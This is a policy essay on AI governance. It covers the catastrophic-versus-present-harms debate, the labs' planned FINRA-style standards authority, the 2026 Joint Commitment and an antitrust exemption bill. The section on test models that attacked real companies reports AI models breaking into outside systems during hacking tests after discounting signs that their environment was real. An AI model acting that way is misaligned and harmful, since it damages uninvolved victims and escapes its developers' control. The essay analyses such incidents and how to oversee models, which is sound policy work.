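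Even a legislature's attention is not completely fixed. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings on AI a year and increases the number about catastrophic risk from two to eight. If the total stays at 20, hearings on present harms fall from 18 to 12. If alarm about AI persuades the committee to hold 30 hearings, those on present harms rise to 22. Critics who argue that catastrophic risk displaces present harms tend to assume that the total is fixed, and their opponents tend to assume that it grows.

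### What governments did with their attention

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and judges it largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but the paper's evidence is easy to check. In 2024 California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. He signed it on 30 October 2023, the day the civil-society groups published their letter about Bletchley.

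Laws on catastrophic risk and on present harms have continued to advance together. In autumn 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and which lets people sue over violations.

Even when a state passes both kinds of law, one may have slowed the other. California might have passed a stronger chatbot law in a year without SB 53. Swoboda and colleagues concede there can be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its effort cleaning training data, which would do little to address worries about a superintelligent system.

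A few official AI initiatives have also kept their focus on catastrophic risks while dropping present harms or making them optional to assess. The third draft of the EU's code of practice made it optional to assess models for large-scale discrimination. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on AI risk. It also recommended that officials evaluate frontier models for threats to national security.

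These cases fit the critics' description better than anything in the research counts. But the Trump administration objected to work on diversity and misinformation in every field, and it would surely have cut that work from AI policy even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Still, the narrow definition of safety probably made such cuts easier, because a government can stop testing for bias and truthfully say that it is still working on AI safety as the FMF defines it.

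Business resistance explains other setbacks more directly. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, because technical standards were late and companies wanted relief. The act's duties on general-purpose models had begun three months earlier. The companies that objected to the high-risk rules were complaining about paperwork, though the dates alone could suggest that catastrophic risk had taken priority.

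Courts have depended less on anyone's agenda because they mostly apply laws that predate ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers by spring 2025, along with suits accusing Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

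The lawsuits support the critics' premise that the companies have a motive to distract from present harms, since those harms can cost them a great deal. But if the companies have tried to distract people, it has not kept them out of court, which weakens the premise that distraction works. It could work better for harms that no existing law covers well, such as the surveillance of workers or the pay of data labelers, because the victims need a legislature to act first.

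### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler way companies could benefit from safety work. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and they present the tests as rigorous to make the promise credible. When legislators propose making such tests compulsory, the companies describe the science as immature and in need of more research. That research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible, and binding rules can be delayed again.

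Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's Amodei, who told California in 2024 that the science was "nascent" and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word in comments to the US government the year before. Yew and Judge also mention the AI Safety Fund's first grants and argue that research by independent academics can lend legitimacy to a system the companies control.

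Some of Yew and Judge's examples concern present harms. Google told European officials that prioritizing privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the AI Act's draft dataset requirements, which partly concerned bias. Companies also advertise using one AI system to supervise another. Yew and Judge argue that this praise for automation hides the workers who label and check data, and can blur who is liable when something goes wrong.

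They add that they do not consider these techniques ineffective. Their evidence consists of company statements and how companies could use them. It does not show that any legislature changed its mind as a result. Amodei's remark can also be both convenient and correct. In 2026, there were still no agreed ways to measure some of the dangers in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law.

The best way to judge whether companies only want delay is to see whether they still call the tests too immature as the science improves. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed mandatory federal testing, which counts somewhat against that reading, though OpenAI did not want the government to have the power to block a release. SB 1047, the bill Amodei was discussing in 2024, addressed catastrophic risk, so citing immature science to resist it did nothing to move attention from present harms to future ones.

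### A convenient fear can be justified

Proof that the companies profit from fear would not show that the fear is mistaken. Smoke alarm makers benefit when people worry about house fires, but house fires are still a real danger.

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published the following year, appealed to the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths has the same expected toll as 10,000 certain deaths.

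The rule is a good answer to the demand that people stop discussing catastrophe, but it is less useful for dividing a budget, because that requires a probability and the critics think the published ones are guesses. Spending on present harms also has the advantage that its results are easier to check. Officials can see whether a regulation against biased hiring software has reduced bias, but if no catastrophe happens, they cannot tell whether a regulation prevented one or was never needed.

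The motive is also less obvious than critics suggest. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that tells officials its product could kill millions invites them to regulate it, but it also tells investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which Bender thinks is the purpose. In May 2026 she told the BBC that such warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers (reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

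### When test models attacked real companies

That summer, models did some of what the companies had warned about. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer when she criticised the pause letter. Within months, four of the FMF's six members had the same kind of accident.

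The incidents fall between catastrophic risk and present harm. They involved cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, which is the core of what the FMF studies, but they had already happened to identifiable victims and were nowhere near a catastrophe. Critics can no longer call AI-driven hacking speculative, and Bender's description of the companies' claims as unsubstantiated now looks wrong about hacking. The incidents do not affect her points about workers and the environment.

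The cause can be read in two ways. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The Stochastic Parrots authors hold that harm follows from the acts of people and corporations, which suggests looking first at the company's role. Its employees configured the test badly, and the company chose to run it. A proponent of that view could fairly object that calling a model reckless makes a corporate failure sound like a machine's misbehaviour.

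Both readings are probably right, and they lead to different remedies. If the model's judgement was at fault, researchers need to train models to stop when a supposed simulation begins to look real. If the company was at fault, it should have to isolate its tests, tell the victims and pay for the damage. A developer could take those three steps without any advance in alignment, and a safety body that worked only on training models to stop would leave the victims uncompensated.

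Present harms can also contribute to catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harm from existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods made people distrust health officials, a pandemic would be harder to stop, even if AI played no part in causing it. On that view, some work on misinformation also reduces catastrophic risk, and a coalition formed to reduce that risk is less effective if it excludes such work.

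Regulators are now deciding how to treat the break-ins. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could escape the act's duties when its safety research harms strangers. People who fear catastrophe and people who want companies to answer for present harms would both have reason to close that gap.

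## The leading labs' plan for their own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that test dangerous models, want to write the rules for those tests. In September 2026 reporters learned that the three companies were planning a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. Unlike FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, the labs' authority would have no government supervisor.

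### How a supervised body became a private one

On 14 July, Hassabis called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its money. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whether open or closed and wherever it came from. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release, and testers would check it for hacking skills, biological dangers and signs of deception. The testers would design the first tests with the labs, but later write their own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. Review would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, after which a model would have to pass before it could be deployed in the United States.

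*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) had proposed a similar body in April, before the essay appeared, and Google adopted the structure in a June white paper. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Altman wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The lab chiefs disagreed mainly about whether government should have the final say.

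Hassabis's version won unusually wide praise. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that even David Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture nine months earlier, but he evidently did not think every rule the labs wanted was designed to hurt startups.

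Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, which would put the body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Stan recounts that officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

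The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three labs had been discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

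According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, the draft order stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before government got further involved. If so, the labs had asked for a supervisor and a fellow member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had helped defeat the request, so they did not choose a private body to escape supervision.

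The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not settled whether it should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests.

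The labs had not settled membership either. 李 reports that the authority would decide which models need evaluation, and that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round. Their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough.

By early December the companies had apparently announced neither a launch nor a charter. Their target date had not passed, but the plan may have changed since September.

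### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must normally register with the SEC and join FINRA. Before admitting a firm, FINRA checks its finances, managers and procedures, and the firm's brokers have to pass examinations. Because membership is legally required, a firm that dislikes the rules cannot resign and keep trading for the public.

FINRA's members fund it through fees that rise with their revenue, number of brokers and amount of trading. A small brokerage therefore pays much less than JPMorgan Chase, although it may spend a larger share of its income on following the rules.

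FINRA's staff draft those rules and its board approves them. FINRA then sends most of them to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change existing rules on its own initiative. Without this power, the brokerages on FINRA's board might leave a convenient gap open for years.

Examiners inspect the members. If they find a serious violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a complaint before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

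That case reflects a general limit on private regulators. American courts let Congress give governmental power to a private body only if a government agency controls how the body uses it. FINRA can bind its members because the SEC supervises it. A standards body without a supervisor cannot compel anyone by law, so it has to rely on its members' consent and on anyone who chooses to require its approval.

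Thomas notes that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, so the largest brokerages cannot fill every industry seat. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can penalise it for failing to enforce its own rules.

| Element | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The labs' planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | A legal duty for most brokerages | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
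| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from the industry | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source seats | Not announced |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | The body writes the tests, with federal agencies involved in those for national security | No government approval |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion | At first none, later no US deployment for a model that fails | Not announced |
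| Appeals | To an internal council, the SEC and the courts | Not specified | Not announced |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government, through an unnamed agency | None |

The difference in the number of members may matter as much as anything in the table. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could damage it by leaving, even if the law let them. If three labs split the authority's budget equally, each could take away a third of it by leaving. The authority's executives would have to consider that before disciplining one of them.

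Thomas expects competition to help with enforcement, because each developer wants its rivals to face scrutiny. That is plausible in a body with many members and a legal duty to enforce, but among three founders, competition could weaken enforcement. If OpenAI demands a strict investigation of Google this month, it can expect Google to demand one of OpenAI next month, and both may decide that leniency suits them better.

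### Strong enough to exclude, too weak to restrain

Smaller developers fear the authority's power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs might set standards that fit their own practices and persuade customers to insist on them, and Cohere would then have to comply with rules it had no part in writing.

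Other critics expect the authority to have too little power over its own members. The Gartner analyst Nader Henein told the trade publication *CIO* that "self-regulation is not viable" because conflicts of interest are unavoidable. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed that there were practical reasons to start with voluntary reviews, but wanted a precise route to compulsory ones and independent audits of compliance. Both were responding to Hassabis's proposal, which included a federal supervisor. Their objections apply more strongly to an authority without one.

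FINRA's record gives the second group some support. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, considers its fines too low and thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay several million dollars now and then than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not label any high-risk firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. The missing labels are weaker evidence than Bennett's criticism of fines from the department he ran, because SLCG advises lawyers who sue brokerages and FINRA's rules give a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff.

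There is also some sign that FINRA's rules led small brokerages to leave the business. FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. But the financial crisis, mergers and the collapse of trading commissions all happened in those years, so it is unclear how many firms left because of the rules.

The fears of Gomez and Henein are compatible, because the authority could be strong enough to shut out Cohere yet too weak to discipline Google. Its power over outsiders would come from customers demanding its certificate, while its power over members would depend on its willingness to penalise them.

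Suppose a group of hospitals decides to buy AI only from certified developers. A startup that has broken no rules and sells the hospitals $40 million of services a year loses $20 million in sales while it waits six months for an accredited auditor. Meanwhile, one of the labs that founded the certifying authority conceals a security failure that the rules required it to report. The authority cannot fine the lab, and it lets the lab keep its certificate because the lab pays a third of the authority's budget.

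| | The authority would withdraw a founder's certificate | The authority would not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers demand certificates | It restrains founders, but may also exclude outsiders | Both complaints are right |
| Customers ignore certificates | It has little power over anyone | It has little power over anyone |

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite the credit rating agencies as the closest parallel to companies that pay for their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. Banking and securities regulations had relied on ratings from a short list of recognised agencies since the 1970s, which made it hard for a new agency to compete. The parallel is closest for the authority's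 accredited auditors, because a lenient auditor that was already recognised could likewise prosper while a stricter one waited for accreditation.

Governments could create demand for certificates even without a law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies might buy AI only from developers that meet the new body's standards, once CAISI had approved them. He adds that developers who take part early would gain an advantage in setting norms that are likely to last. He means this as a reason to join, but it also describes what Gomez fears.

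Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He probably meant to reassure companies that tests would not harm them. But a developer whose model fell just short of the frontier benchmarks would be exempt from the tests, so its competitors would get the prestige and it would have no test results to show nervous customers.

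The plan would address both complaints if it required the authority to certify any developer that met its published standard, within a fixed time and at cost, and to withdraw the certificate from any developer that broke the rules. Startups could then join, and even a founding lab could be removed. Withdrawal is harder to arrange, because the founding labs would have to give the decision to people they could not dismiss and agree in advance to keep funding the authority after it ruled against them.

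### Who would sit on the board

Hassabis answered the charge of exclusion before anyone made it. Under his plan, any organisation could become a frontier lab by building a model that met the benchmarks, and startup and university models that did not meet them would be exempt. The board would include open-source representatives and have an independent majority. These terms are better than those of the FMF, whose operating board consists of its members' staff.

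An open-source seat would give outsiders an early look at drafts and a representative who could object to them, but little power to block them. On a hypothetical board of 15, with eight independent members, four from the labs, two from government and one from the open-source community, the labs would need only four of the independents for a majority. They could lose a vote only if most of the independents opposed them, so it matters a great deal who chooses those members.

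Thomas sensibly proposes that a new independent governor should need a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors, with the supervisor able to veto the choice. Member companies would elect the industry governors rather than each having its own seat. The first independent governors cannot be chosen this way because there are no sitting ones to vote, so Thomas would have Congress name them or set up a mixed selection committee. The planned authority has no statute, so its founders would presumably choose the first independent governors, who would then help choose their successors.

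The names under discussion in September were at least varied, and included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 notes that the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Christiano might not qualify as a public governor under that rule, though it would not normally apply to a scientific adviser.

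Independent members can also lose their independence over time, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". A public governor may hope for a job in the industry, or may spend ten years hearing mostly from its engineers.

### The case for a private body

The practical argument for a private body is that government has struggled to staff this work. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which no civil service will match. The government's testing body has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice, who had once worked for Anthropic. A private body could pay more, and its director would not be replaced whenever the White House changed its mind.

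The standards body's freedom from politics also leaves it answerable mostly to its founders. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, reject industry-led self-regulation and want legislation that gives civil society and the people affected by AI a say. Such a law may be best, but Congress has not passed one. For the next year or two, the alternative to a private standard may be the White House's unpublished review framework. A private standard that anyone could read would be better for every developer who isn't briefed on that framework.

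Private standards can be open to outsiders. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate online, publishes its drafts and lets anyone comment on them or join the discussion without paying for membership. Large companies still have more influence because they can pay engineers to attend full-time, but a student who finds a mistake in a draft can get it fixed. The FMF has partly followed this approach by inviting public comments on its scheme for rating jailbreaks, though it will still decide which comments to accept.

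Like the government, the authority would have good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the standard a model has to meet, the evidence an auditor must collect and the grounds of appeal. It would also need excellent security. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

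They would divide the work so that no single body or corporate funder controlled all of it. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The labs would also promise funding and model access together for several years, so that a company unhappy with a result could not quietly withdraw either.

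Neutral funding may be hard to find in a small field. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. Thomas would instead charge cloud providers that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Startups would pay in proportion to their use, rather than bear the kind of fixed cost that burdens small firms most. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest cloud providers, so much of the money would still pass through the labs and their investors.

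His design is less generous to open-weight developers. Companies that deploy open models would have to follow the supervisor's rules but would have no part in the self-regulatory body. To soften this, the supervisor would keep a registry of open models tested at public expense, so that startups using them would not each have to pay for testing. The planned authority has no supervisor to keep such a registry, and the labs have little reason to pay for tests that would help their cheapest competitors.

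### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, five days after the report on the planned authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Nvidia and xAI are not in the FMF, and two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

The signatories agreed to four points. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes them as centred on internal controls and independent audits. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. Outside evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the company's progress.

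The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg described it as a start. He and Huang, whose opposition had reportedly stalled the supervised body two months earlier, both signed, so they evidently did not object to safety promises in general. Their earlier opposition is consistent with wanting promises that nobody can enforce.

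The promise about oversight staff addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. An empowered safety team might have delayed the tests. But the agreement gives nobody outside the company a right to find out if an executive overrules the team again, and sets no penalty for doing so.

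Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the Commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Since the Commitment is voluntary and covers six very large companies, it adds no legal duty that could burden a startup, which would be one of a libertarian's main worries about a law.

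Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, had made the opposite case before the companies signed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the labs need more than self-regulation if their decisions are to serve the public. In 2024, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* had called for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards, because without one some companies would cut corners and the rest of society would bear the consequences. Brookings nonetheless called Hassabis's proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving" but wise, and added that well-made standards could serve the public as well as the companies.

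The Brookings argument about cutting corners applies to the Joint Commitment. Suppose all six companies would prefer to spend two extra months testing each model if the others did the same. If one of them skips the extra tests and releases first, it takes customers from the other five and faces no penalty. Each company knows this, so each has a reason to skip the tests even if its promise was sincere. A supervisor that could punish the first company to break its word would make the promise easier for the others to keep. Competition law would determine whether the labs could punish one another.

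### What became of the promises of 2023

The companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023, seven of them, the FMF's six current members and Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Nine more companies signed later. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability* welcomed the commitments at the time as a sign that self-regulation was a viable solution.

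*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke each promise into specific actions and gave each of the 16 companies credit for those it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the FMF's six members took the top six places with at least 60% each, so the other ten must have averaged less than 50%.

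The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the promise most relevant to theft by criminals or foreign governments. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A low score shows that a company disclosed little, not necessarily that its security is poor. A lab might guard its weights carefully but not say how, because the details could help a thief. But a customer or regulator reading the same public documents cannot tell that lab from a careless one. Confidential inspection would solve this problem, which is one of the better arguments for the kind of outside auditor the Joint Commitment promises.

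The members' high scores are weaker evidence of the FMF's influence than they look, because its conditions for joining already require much the same things as several of the 2023 promises. Members could therefore score well even if the FMF had done nothing to improve their practices. OpenAI, for example, published a long account of GPT-4's risks, including the results of outside testing, in March 2023, four months before the FMF existed.

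The scoring may also favour members directly. In 2023 the companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and joining the FMF is an obvious way to do that. The six members also signed in the first group, so they had longer to comply than the nine companies that followed, and they may have had more say over the wording. They are large, closely watched businesses with staff to write public reports. Any of these differences could have raised their scores even if the FMF changed no one's conduct.

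Inflection signed with the first group and never joined the FMF, which would make it the natural comparison, but it largely stopped developing frontier models in 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how membership would have affected it. Amazon and Meta offer a better test because they signed in July 2023 and joined the FMF ten months later. A researcher could score their disclosures before and after they joined, then compare the change with the change at companies such as Nvidia and IBM, which made the same promises but didn't join. Even a large improvement would only be suggestive, with just two companies to study.

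## Antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

A lab that spends two extra months testing a model needs to trust its rivals to do the same. But a binding agreement between labs to delay releases may be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Some frontier developers and members of Congress want an exemption for safety work, which critics regard as permission to form a cartel.

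### Why a joint delay resembles a cartel

American courts judge agreements among competitors in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, usually in a market where the parties have enough power to raise prices. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

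If three oil companies agree to pump 10% less, the price of oil rises, and a court will hold the agreement illegal per se. Three AI developers that agree to hold back new models also reduce what customers can buy. Customers keep paying for older models, and no developer has to cut prices to compete with a rival's better model. A court might still apply the rule of reason because a delay for safety testing is unlike an ordinary cartel, but a careful lawyer would not rely on that.

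A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this precedent arguably stops courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition.

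Much safety cooperation avoids antitrust problems. Companies can usually publish test methods or pay for research together, because each remains free to release its models when it likes.

### Collusion is illegal, but capture usually is not

Antitrust law is much more lenient when firms get the government to restrict competition, as in regulatory capture, than when they restrict it themselves, as in a cartel. In the 1950s, a group of railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, the same rivalry that Stigler studied through truck weight limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, because companies may ask the government for laws even if they want those laws to harm a competitor.

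Customers can sue if three labs agree among themselves to wait 60 days, but they have no antitrust claim if the labs persuade Congress to impose the same 60-day wait on every developer. Lobbying does not prove collusion, but even lawful lobbying can lead to regulatory capture.

Private standards bodies fall between the two. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a model code that many governments adopted as law. The Court held that the company in the case could not escape antitrust liability by calling this an appeal to government. The labs' planned standards authority would run the same risk if its founders used a safety standard to exclude a competitor's product.

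### What Forum members would not discuss

The campaign for an exemption began mainly in response to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never obtains the original model's weights, but its own model acquires many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American labs object when Chinese competitors use fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

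Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the fullest case for an exemption, explains why copying a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The copy does not reliably inherit the original's safeguards, and the developer who made it may then publish its weights.

Each company can look for suspicious patterns in its own traffic but cannot see what the same people are asking its competitors' models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share network origins, signs of suspicious accounts and coded versions of prompts, which they could match without revealing the text.

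Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He also testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

Meserole was well placed to know what the members had discussed, but his testimony does not show that the law required them to stay silent. Just Security presumes that existing law permits some sharing of this kind, and FMF members have exchanged information about other threats since March 2025. Still, a company's lawyers may advise against a lawful conversation if defending it in court could take years.

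Identifying distillation is also less risky for competition than countering it. Suppose five labs share a list of suspected accounts and all refuse to serve them. A startup listed by mistake would lose access to most of the best closed models at once, and antitrust lawyers might call that a boycott.

### What the Act would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, alongside two sponsors in the House. The exemption would cover cooperation against six risks:

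1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, contain or shut it down.
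5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Weak security lets someone gain unauthorised access to AI, which creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The list offers some protection to American startups, because the labs could not easily use the exemption to act together against a domestic rival with a harmless model. The first risk covers distillation only if one of the four countries, or an organisation under its control, is behind it. The sixth could cover an American company that distils a competitor's model, but only if doing so creates a substantial risk of something like a weapon or a loss of control.

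The exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. This second permission covers much more than a short pause before release, since competitors could agree to train less capable models.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The Act's definition of that phrase allows other purposes in an insubstantial part of the conduct. This test is demanding for a business that also profits from the delay. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit its use for anything other than reducing a covered risk.

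Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply, and the Act sets no limit on how long the delay could last. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect the companies from such an order if they failed to prove their purpose or if the government showed that their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

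The sponsors describe the limits as tighter than they are. A release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, monopolisation and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition restricts only the permission to share information, not the permission to delay. Companies that fixed prices during a delay would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, because a higher price does not make a model safer. Boycotts are more worrying because companies could describe a joint refusal to serve someone as a limit on the "use" of AI.

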